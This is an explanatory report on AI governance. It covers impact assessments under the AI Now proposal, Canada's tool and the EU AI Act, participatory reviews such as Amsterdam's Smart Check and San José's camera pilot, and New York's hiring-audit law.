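Badly designed studies of people can also mislead by looking rigorous. Bo and colleagues use the term *human-washing* for superficially including people in research to make it appear valid. A company might let a few hundred users try an assistant, ask whether they were satisfied and announce that it had tested the product on real people. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that such a test could rank a less accurate assistant above a more accurate one. Bo and colleagues therefore warn against making studies of people a checklist requirement before researchers have the training and money to do them well.

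The technical researcher who complained about single metrics also pointed out that developers update models too often for researchers to test every version on people. This may be the hardest objection to answer. Fang and colleagues' trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and a company could fairly say that its current product behaves differently.

Kirk and colleagues offer a partial answer by studying a behaviour that many models share. Once a trial has shown how people respond to different amounts of relationship-seeking, engineers can score a new model on the same scale without recruiting more participants. Researchers would still need to repeat the trial periodically, since people who have grown up with friendly machines may respond to them differently.

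## How an impact assessment is carried out

An impact assessment is meant to inform a decision about an AI system before it is made, such as a city's decision whether to buy one. Trials, audits and public inquiries study systems that people are already using. The idea comes from older fields, especially environmental law. American federal agencies have to describe in writing how their plans would affect the environment. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) says that many people credit these statements with making agencies take the environment more seriously, though they have by no means ended environmental damage.

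Guides to assessing AI divide the work differently, but the basic procedure is similar. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) groups planning, scoping and finding risks together, then turns to analysing and managing them. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, has five phases and is mainly for public authorities. Another invented case shows how the procedure works.

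### A waiting list, step by step

A city has 6,000 households waiting for public housing and about 400 flats to offer each year. It wants to buy software that predicts how badly each household needs a home and reorders the list every night. Officers would offer each empty flat to the household at the top. Before signing the contract, the city asks a housing officer, a lawyer, a data analyst and a social worker to assess the plan.

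The team begins by defining the system and how the city will use it. Reisman and colleagues argue that the definition must cover more than software, because bias can also come from how people interpret its results. But it shouldn't be so broad that an agency has to assess the spell-checker an official uses on meeting notes. The team's definition covers the nightly ranking, the officers who make the offers, and the website that comes with the software, where applicants must confirm their details every six months or lose their place.

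Next, the team lists the people affected, including the applicants, their children, the officers, and people who need a home but never apply. The team also looks for groups of applicants whose circumstances differ from the rest, such as the roughly 300 families who live in shelters and the applicants who have left violent partners.

For each group, the team asks what could go wrong, whether the software fails or works as intended. The team finds some answers in taxonomies of harm and incident databases. The social worker also phones the shelters, whose staff explain that families often change phone numbers and miss messages. Last year, one in five families failed to return a similar form on paper. If the same share missed the online deadline, 60 of the families in greatest need would drop off the list.

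The team then rates the severity and likelihood of each harm. The European Commission's method for EU-funded researchers has four levels for each, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. Researchers rate every right separately, without numeric scores or averages across rights.

The team rates severity and likelihood in words because combining numerical scores can obscure serious harms. If the team scored each from 1 to 4 and multiplied the two, a trivial harm that is almost certain and a deadly one that is very unlikely would both score 4. An average could also hide a grave danger to a few people among mild effects on everybody else.

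| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family in a shelter misses the online deadline and loses its place | High | High | An officer phones the shelter before removing anyone |
| Someone who fled a violent partner receives an offer in the partner's street | Very high | Low | Applicants can rule out areas without giving a reason |
| The software ranks people with incomplete medical records too low | High | Unknown | Caseworkers rank a sample of households themselves and compare the results |

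When the team chooses measures, it also has to find someone to carry them out, which the office that handed out emergency rent money failed to do. The team asks who will make the phone calls and how many hours the calls will take. It then rates the risks again, assuming the measures are in place. If a serious risk remains, the team can advise the city not to buy the software.

The city publishes the assessment while people can still object, and sets a date to repeat it. A major change to the software would also require a new assessment. After the first online deadline, the team finds that 40 shelter families have lost their places. That is fewer than the predicted 60, but the phone calls are clearly not enough, so the team recommends abolishing the deadline for people in shelters.

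Much depended on one conversation with the shelters. Without it, the table would have had one row fewer and looked just as complete.

### AI Now's proposal

In a proposal for the AI Now Institute, an American organization that studies the social effects of AI, Reisman and colleagues wanted the public to have a say before a public agency commits to an automated decision system. The agency would publish its definition of "automated decision system" and disclose each system's purpose, reach and timetable. It would assess the possible harms, talk to affected communities and plan how outside researchers could study the system once it was in use. The public could then comment.

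People could also challenge an agency that broke these rules or overlooked a serious concern. If the agency refused to fix the problem, they could go to an oversight body or a court, which could stop it from using the system. Reisman and colleagues considered this essential, because without oversight an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". They also wanted agencies to renew their assessments regularly, perhaps every two years.

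The timing gives the agency bargaining power. Before signing, the city could require the supplier to give up any claim that its test results are trade secrets. Afterwards, the supplier would have little reason to agree.

Agencies acquire some systems without buying them. The data analysis company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the software less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire. The AI Now proposal therefore covers any automated decision system, however the agency acquires it.

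On paper, this proposal would give a family in a shelter more power than either the Canadian or the European rules. The family would still need to hear about the software, understand the assessment and find the time to object. Organised groups would probably make most of the comments, so a comment period can't replace the social worker's phone call. Outside research would also need funding, which Reisman and colleagues acknowledge would be a challenge.

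### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, before they automate administrative decisions. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The questions about data (55 points) and about effects on people and the environment (52 points) count most. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks.

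The score determines which of four impact levels applies. Level I covers scores up to 25 percent of the maximum, Level II up to 50 percent, Level III up to 75 percent and Level IV anything higher. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15 percent from its risk score.

Suppose the waiting-list software scored 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 percent. That would put it in Level III, "high impact". If the city earned 61 of the 77 points for reducing risk, or 79 percent, it would get no deduction. One more point would take it past the 80 percent mark and lower the software's risk score to 76.5, which is 45 percent of the maximum and falls in Level II.

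The level determines some of the safeguards, including the type of peer review and how far people must be involved in decisions. Other duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring results and giving people a way to challenge decisions. One of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system for managing employment insurance work. The system scored 30 on an earlier version of the questionnaire and was placed in Level I, which required no peer review or public notice. That rating may be right, but software that only organises work can still do harm, as it did in the office with the pile of unopened files.

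Every department answers the same questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match what it built. Departments must publish the final results in English and French and update them on a schedule. Because the questions are the same and the results are public, outsiders can compare systems much more easily than if each department wrote an essay in its own style.

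The scoring also has some odd effects. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points for reducing risk, so a department could score zero for it and still get the deduction. Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it makes a system look safer when its owners know less. The team assessing the waiting list wrote "unknown" beside one risk and planned a test to find out more.

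In the present version of the assessment, departments are asked for reasons and descriptions as well as yes-or-no answers. An older criticism was that yes-or-no answers did not force a department to explain how its system works. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress and have changed its criteria and scoring.

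### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect *fundamental rights*, such as privacy, equal treatment and access to a fair hearing. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. High-risk systems include those that help authorities decide who is eligible for essential public services, so a European city with the waiting-list software would probably have to comply. Systems for running critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt from this duty.

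The assessment must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks become real, including how it will handle complaints

Unlike Canada's tool, Article 27 has no scoring system that determines which safeguards are required. The deployer must send its results to the national authority that enforces the act, but doesn't need the authority's approval before using the system. It must also update the assessment when it goes out of date.

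Article 27 does not require deployers to consult affected people. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory method, points out that the act's Recital 96 suggests involving them, but a recital explains a law and creates no duty by itself. European data protection law goes slightly further by requiring organisations that assess risky uses of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

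The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law passed that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them to 2 December 2027, including the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. The preamble to the law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that late technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance harder than expected.

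EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, warns that systems already on the market by December 2027 may avoid the full requirements unless someone modifies them substantially. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A city that bought its waiting-list software in 2026 and left it unchanged might therefore not have to assess it for almost four years.

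Deployers will eventually have to use an official form. In November 2026, the European Commission opened a draft for comment until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). It also asked deployers to try the draft on their own systems.

### One assessment or two?

Many of these deployers already have to write a data protection impact assessment. Under the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026), a deployer can refer to that assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already meets a requirement of Article 27.

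EDRi fears that some deployers will claim the data protection assessment covers everything and skip the rest. In its experience, most organisations concentrate on data security in these assessments. But a system can harm people in ways that have little to do with personal data, for instance through its design or automation itself.

There is also a good case for avoiding duplication. The data protection assessment for the waiting list would already describe which records the software uses and who can see them, and repeating this would protect nobody. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from Catalonia, shows how an organisation can describe a project once and use the description for both assessments. EDRi accepts cross-references where the earlier document actually covers the same issue. ECNL, one of the groups behind the EDRi paper, had itself recommended them, according to its *AI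 Omnibus* (2026). It was more worried that data protection assessments would replace the new ones altogether, a possibility that lawmakers rejected.

The dispute is therefore mostly about what deployers will do in practice. A data protection assessment could easily miss the online deadline, because a family can lose its place even if every record about it is accurate and secure. The law still requires the city to assess that risk, but someone at the authority would have to notice if the city left it out. The official form could make omissions easier to spot by asking about harms that don't involve personal data.

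### When impacts replace harms

A completed form can meet every requirement and still miss the harms people suffer. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, trace this problem to the difference between harms and impacts. Assessors can't record harms before they happen, so they record impacts, which an organisation can measure and compare. In environmental assessments, for example, they estimate how much pollution will enter a river, while the harms are the illnesses that follow and the loss of a place to swim.

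Such substitutes are useful only while they closely track the harm. For example, the city might promise to remove fewer shelter families from the list. It could get the number removed down to zero by keeping those families on the list but marking them "inactive", so that they never receive an offer. The assessment would then record no impact, even though the families would still be in the shelter.

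Metcalf and colleagues give the example of an assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility carried out in 2018, after violence had forced about 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. Critics had accused Facebook of playing a key role in the conflict. The firm warned that accounts used to spread hatred or incite violence "may not be identified and removed", and classed this as an impact on the right to security. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment did not mention the refugee crisis. It mentioned genocide twice, once when discussing Facebook's removal of military officials and once when discussing help the company could offer victims.

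The example also suggests that an assessment written in abstract terms can still help. Metcalf and colleagues say that the assessment, along with public pressure, contributed to Facebook's decision to remove pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military. But it came too late to protect the refugees, and no outside body had the power to act on its findings.

That lack of outside power is central to their argument. They say an assessment makes an organisation accountable only if somebody else can judge it and demand changes. A company that judges its own assessment can gradually decide for itself what counts as an impact and as complying with the law. AI Now's proposal gives the courts part of this outside role. In Canada, Treasury Board staff oversee whether departments comply, and in the European Union national authorities receive the results.

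Metcalf and colleagues also describe a circular problem they call the "assessor's regress". An assessment is adequate if it finds the possible harms, but assessors learn what the possible harms are by doing the assessment, so they can never be certain that the list is complete. Metcalf and colleagues propose that technical experts, social scientists, regulators and affected people agree on what the assessment must cover, and that some body be able to demand changes.

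This would probably improve most assessments, as the call to the shelters improved the assessment of the waiting list. But agreement doesn't prove that a list is complete, since everyone involved may overlook the same thing. Standard measures are also useful. They help an authority that receives hundreds of assessments decide which to examine first, and a high false positive rate is a useful warning even though it doesn't measure anyone's suffering. Metcalf and colleagues accept that such measures are essential, but object to relying on them alone.

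### Do assessments foresee the harm?

Metcalf and colleagues base their case on the history of impact assessments and on examples. Neither they nor Reisman and colleagues measure how often completed assessments missed harms that later occurred. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations developing, selling or using AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. This is a reason to doubt the quality of many assessments, though an official form might help.

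Researchers could test how well impact assessments predict harm by comparing Canada's published assessments with later complaints, appeals and audits. They would have to be careful with predicted harms that never happened, because the assessment may have helped prevent them. For example, if the city's phone calls had saved every shelter family's place, the prediction of 60 lost places would have looked wrong.

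Harms that nobody had predicted would be easier to interpret. If the assessors had never mentioned wheelchair users, and appeals showed that the software had ranked them too low, the assessors would clearly have missed something. This test would still depend on people knowing that they could appeal.

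## Participatory review: what happens when affected people judge a system

In the invented assessment of the housing waiting list, shelter staff provided the most useful information. The families living in the shelters probably knew even more about missed messages and lost forms, but the team never asked them. Participatory reviews are meant to include such people, although some reviews give them far more power than others.

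### Informed, consulted or deciding

If the city tells the families about its new software, it has informed them. If it asks for their opinion and then does what it thinks best, it has consulted them. The families decide only if the city has to accept their answer, including a refusal. Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of these degrees of participation in 1969, during disputes over urban renewal in American cities. Pandey and Saxena (2026) explain in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that on the bottom rungs, institutions keep the power to define participation. The top rung requires authority that the community holds independently.

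Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026) collects records of 131 projects in which outsiders could influence an AI system. Communities led 39 of the projects and helped design the system in another 26. Only six were public consultations. By contrast, Pandey and Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects merely consulted people. The two results are compatible because Mushkani left out projects with no documented way for people to affect decisions. The collection also doesn't cover every such project, and half its records come from North America and Europe, partly because the searches were mainly in English and German.

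Mushkani also recorded the stages at which people took part. In 85 projects they helped define the problem, in 72 they had a role in governance, and in 57 they helped evaluate the system. Only 16 projects involved them in training a model and nine in developing one. Outsiders therefore seem to have more say over a system's purpose and performance than over how engineers build it.

### Two evenings with a community group

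Data & Society spent 18 months developing a method that city staff can use without a large technical team. Its starter guide, *START HERE*, compares the approach to lowering the kerb at a street crossing. People in wheelchairs notice a high kerb first, but parents with prams and delivery workers also benefit when it is lowered.

Staff list the community organisations whose members the system could affect, then hold two 90-minute sessions with each organisation. The first explains what AI is, and the second asks what people hope for, expect and fear from the system under review. The *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* page supplies scripts, slides and consent forms in English and Spanish, along with a template for a public report that staff should also share with participants.

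Much of the guide is about how to get people to take part. It recommends interpreters, childcare, snacks, gift cards for participants, a fee for the organisation, and a contact who will answer questions afterwards. The best time to start is while the agency is still defining the problem, before it has committed money to a product.

The method is meant to find blind spots, not to measure how large or how common a harm will be. Three hours of conversation could well have uncovered the missed messages at the shelters. But the method could miss people who belong to no organisation. Another weakness is that the agency considering the system may also explain AI to the participants, so a sceptical speaker at the first session would help.

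### Asking people to imagine the harm

*ECHO*, by Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, describes a more structured method that an assessor can use before a system exists. It presents people with short scenarios, each about one source of bias and one person or organisation involved. In a hiring scenario, for example, the training data might leave out some kinds of applicant. Participants choose up to two likely harms from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. The researchers put the most common answers in a grid, with a row for each person or organisation and a column for each source of bias.

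In one study, 251 students at two European universities judged what harms AI systems could cause, after a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. For patients facing a biased diagnostic tool, students most often chose damage to health and well-being. For job applicants, they mostly chose lost opportunities. Some other answers were less obvious. When a diagnostic tool relied on a poor stand-in for what it was supposed to measure, 63 percent said it could deny a patient group the chance to define its own identity.

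For developers, the grid links a possible harm to a technical decision, which a community meeting may not do. But each scenario received only about 16 responses, and the researchers call their statistical analysis exploratory. They found strong evidence that different biases led students to expect different harms in only one of the eight combinations of field and role.

Most of the students were young and studied computer science or similar subjects. They were imagining a patient's problems, and the study did not set out to recruit people whom such a system had harmed. GPT-4 helped write the scenarios and answered the questions as an extra participant. The list of harms left out those to society as a whole, and participants could not add harms of their own. The trial therefore shows that the procedure is workable, but not that it captures what affected people would say.

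### Amsterdam builds Smart Check

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam judged a real system, Smart Check, and the city let journalists examine what happened afterward. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker checked the application and could refer it to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to choose more accurately whom to investigate.

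According to the Pulitzer Center, the model used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It learned from 3,400 past investigations which inputs went with applications that deserved a closer look. The designers picked a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. They left out sex, nationality and eventually age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background indirectly.

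The training data still had problems. More than half of the files were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The labels also depended partly on investigators' opinions.

The city sought advice from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment and a separate human rights assessment. It also describes human checks in which one employee would decide whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

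The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included welfare recipients and people from advocacy groups, was not persuaded. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 and returned for two more meetings. In March 2022 the Council said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the Council objected that using age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to find a few irregularities, and that there was too little transparency and democratic control.

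The developers removed age and some other inputs, but the city continued the project. In Arnstein's terms, it had consulted the Council about whether to build Smart Check but took its advice only on how to build it. The elected city council had even less say at this stage. It learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it, and the Green Party councillor Elisabeth IJmker said that members were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

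### Was it disproportionate?

The Participation Council argued that using an algorithm on all applications was disproportionate because only about 3 percent were fraudulent. A hypothetical example supports this argument. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a tool that catches 80 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest applications would make 24 correct flags and 97 wrong ones, so about four out of five people it flags would have done nothing wrong.

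Investigating 121 people at random would uncover only three or four frauds, so the tool is much better than chance. But the city's existing caseworkers, at their usual rate, would have flagged about 70 of the 1,000 applications. If slightly more than half of those flags were mistaken, the caseworkers would have troubled fewer than 40 people needlessly, compared with 97 for the tool.

The result depends heavily on the error rate. If the tool wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest applications instead of 10 percent, it would make only 29 mistakes, and nearly half of its flags would be correct. That would be about as good as the caseworkers' record, although the comparison is rough because investigations also uncover innocent errors. The Council's 3 percent figure is therefore a powerful argument against a mediocre tool, but less so against a precise one.

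Its objection about personal data would apply even to a tool that made no mistakes, since the software would still process everybody's records to find a few problems. The city could fairly reply that caseworkers already read every application. Whether a computer's search through the same records is more intrusive is a question of values, and recipients are at least as entitled to answer it as the engineers are.

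### The bias changes direction

In May 2022, two months after the Council's letter, the city ran the first model on recent applications. Because a tool generally cannot meet every definition of fairness at once, the city had chosen one, under which the people wrongly flagged should make up the same share of all applicants in each group. The model failed this test. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, even though it had no information about nationality. The Council had gotten suspect inputs removed, but the remaining inputs could still correlate with a person's background.

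The team tried to correct this by *reweighting* the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators labelled 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applications as worth investigating. If each of these Western cases counts as 1.25 cases and each of these non-Western cases as 0.83, both groups have about 50 such cases. The remaining cases get the opposite weights. This weakens the link between a non-Western background and suspicion in the data the model learns from.

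In the city's tests, reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities. It also unintentionally widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Satisfied with the main result, the city tested Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
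| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30 percent | Men, by 14 percent |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22 percent |

The biases had reversed in the pilot, and nobody has fully explained why, though chance may have played a part. If equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 people, a gap of 22 percent would mean 44 women and 36 men, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With numbers this small, nobody could tell whether Smart Check was discriminating.

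### Did it beat the caseworkers?

The city and the journalists disagree about how well the pilot went. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists found that Smart Check flagged more people than before and was no better at picking out applications that deserved investigation.

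The journalists' accounts also differ on whether people still screened applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center story says that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim about which was better must rest on a comparison between the pilot and caseworkers' results on other applications, perhaps from a different period.

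Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra flags to a flagging threshold that was probably too low, because the model was trained on files in which problems were far more common than among real applicants. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the shifting bias was harder to fix, and some of the team wanted about another year to work on it.

In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

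According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a crucial role in Smart Check's development. That seems fair for the choice of inputs, but the city continued the project for 20 months after the Participation Council asked it to stop, and ended it only after the city's own test went wrong. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

### The caseworkers were biased too

Stopping Smart Check returned the decision to caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a choice. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but postponed it several times.

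This is a serious reply, and the test that exposed the caseworkers' bias was one of the project's most useful results. A review that examines only the software can protect an unfair office from scrutiny. Other Dutch evidence supports the reply. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis at a national benefits agency found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had held the analysis since December.

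The caseworkers' bias does not resolve the Participation Council's objection, however, because comparing caseworkers with Smart Check assumes that the city's main problem is choosing whom to investigate, which the Council disputed. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the group had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that would look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

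Its demand now has wider support. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and asked public bodies to stop using them in the meantime, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*. The Dutch group Algorithm Audit would allow such profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions.

### San José's cameras

In San José, California, a review took place while the city was still testing a system. In July 2023 the city council asked staff to find out whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on one of its vehicles, which periodically drove through one district, and companies used the images to train software to recognise objects, including potholes and illegally dumped rubbish as well as tents and vehicles in which people were living.

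*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a review in which the city's digital privacy office worked with Data & Society to hear from community organisations. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to punish people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They asked what the software was for, and whether the city was doing enough about the high rents that had pushed people into their cars.

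None of this concerned the software's accuracy. A model that recognised every lived-in vehicle correctly would have made the residents' main fear more likely to come true, because officials could have found the vehicles more easily.

While the review was under way, the *Guardian* reported on the pilot on its front page. A public outcry followed, and the city stopped trying to detect tents and lived-in vehicles. It turned instead to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the review. The city seems to have acted because of the article, so nobody can tell what it would have done with the review's findings alone.

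Young and Kneese do not credit their own method with the victory. They conclude that such assessments are largely procedural, seldom contain anything that compels an organisation to act, and depend on political will and outside pressure. Their verdict is more believable because they work for the organisation that developed the method and had reason to present the case more favourably.

They recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, hold some sessions in public and consider working with journalists. City staff told them that an earlier or more public review could have answered some of the concerns in the article. But assessors usually need the agency's cooperation to see a system, and an agency may be less willing to cooperate with people who brief reporters. Private sessions also matter for those most at risk, such as someone living in a van who may not want to say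 in public where it is parked.

### Participation-washing

*Participation-washing* means involving people mainly to make a decision look legitimate. Mona Sloane and colleagues have criticised the practice in machine learning, and Abeba Birhane and colleagues warned in 2022 that organisations can co-opt participation for their own ends. Pandey and Saxena, summarising this work, write that an organisation can use a consultation to justify a decision that participants never had the power to change. They also quote a public-sector director from another study, who said that sharing power "feels a little foreign".

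Pandey and Saxena try to explain why this keeps happening. They examined 22 documents about three American cases, including Allegheny County's child welfare tool. They argue that an agency can account only for what it records, and that it chooses the categories in advance. It can easily record attendance or a suggestion about data security, but a demand to abandon the project may not fit any category. They call this the "legibility trap".

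A county document about the Allegheny tool mentions six meetings about the project but doesn't describe what participants said. The outsiders named in a separate evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no sign in the documents that families had taken part, or that officials had considered whether evidence of poverty should count as evidence of danger to a child.

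The documents don't rule out that someone listened to families, and two of the tool's builders co-wrote a 2019 study of affected people's views on such systems. Agencies also sometimes acknowledge a refusal. Amsterdam's Participation Council said plainly that Smart Check should stop, and the city's own account repeats this. But the Council lacked the authority to make the city comply.

Pandey and Saxena's case from Oakland, California, comes closer to providing such authority. Before the city can acquire surveillance technology, the elected city council must consider a recommendation from a Privacy Advisory Commission, conclude that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, and approve the acquisition. Pandey and Saxena identify four features that give participation some force there: a power of refusal written into law beforehand, a reviewing body independent of the police, a burden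 of proof on the agency, and annual reports.

Even so, the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give the commission documents it requested. The affected people also could not veto a system, because the commission advised the elected council, which made the final decision.

### Who speaks for whom, and who pays?

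There is a good argument for leaving the decision with elected politicians. Nobody can be sure that the 15-member Participation Council reflected the views of Amsterdam's welfare recipients, who numbered about 35,000 at the end of 2024. Recipients whom Smart Check might have saved from debt had an interest in it too. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. But after the childcare benefits scandal, that emotion also came from experience.

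People affected by a system can disagree about it. In 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told Detroit's city council that the police were using racially biased facial recognition against black residents. Councilmember James Tate replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena object that his reply turned a criticism of racial injustice into one preference among several. But Detroit is a majority-black city, so many victims of crime there are presumably black too. Reviewers need to hear from both critics like Petty and victims of crime, and giving either group a veto would silence the other.

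Participating also takes time. After years of campaigning, Petty said she was "beyond exhausted". Detroit passed a law in 2021 requiring a public hearing and a council vote on new surveillance technology, but the law exempted emergencies and let the police define them. Pandey and Saxena think it is harmful in itself to repeatedly ask people to speak and then not respond. They infer this from theory and campaigners' statements rather than from a study of participants' health or later political activity, but the idea is plausible enough to test.

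Data & Society's gift cards and fees solve part of this problem, because they pay people for an evening or two, but not for years of reading contracts and attending hearings. Oakland's volunteers would have needed paid staff to match the departments they were supposed to oversee. Agencies could also save people's time by saying at the start which decisions remain open. Residents who know that the city has already signed the contract may prefer to contact a journalist instead of attending a meeting.

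### Letting the public write a chatbot's rules

A general-purpose model has users all over the world, so it is much harder to decide whom to invite. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write the rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's proposals and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

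The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and revise its own answers. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The team then trained one model on the public's version and another on the company's, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI.

The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights.

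The experiment is good evidence that public input need not make a model less capable. But the participants were only consulted, because the company and its partner chose the process, edited the statements and decided what to do with the results. The sample represented American adults, so it included few people from any small group and nobody from other countries where people use the model. Anyone whom a chatbot had harmed would have had the same say as each of the other thousand or so participants.

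## What studies of compliance rules show

Amsterdam's Participation Council could ask the city to abandon Smart Check, but no law obliged the city to agree. Elsewhere, legislators have required organisations that use AI to take steps such as testing it, publishing the results and telling the people it affects. Researchers study whether organisations comply with these laws and whether anyone is better off when they do. In the best-studied case, it has been hard to establish even whether organisations comply.

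New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use in hiring and promotion. The city adopted it in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024) write in *Null Compliance* that New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

### What New York requires

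An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor each year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the notice must inform candidates of a right to "opt out". But Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to offer another method unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability, so a candidate who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere.

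The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool passes 300 of 1,000 women who apply for jobs and 400 of 1,000 men, the selection rates are 30 and 40 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75.

An impact ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8, the "four-fifths" guideline that American regulators treat as a first sign of possible discrimination. Yet an employer that publishes this ratio has complied with Local Law 144 and can keep using the software, because the law sets no minimum ratio and requires no remedy. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but other bodies enforce them, including the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

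The law relies on publicity instead. Candidates are supposed to avoid employers whose audits show bad results, and employers who fear losing candidates or being sued are supposed to demand fairer software. This works only if people can find the audits.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested this in autumn 2023 with 155 students at Cornell University. After an hour of training, the students searched employers' websites and job advertisements as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates.

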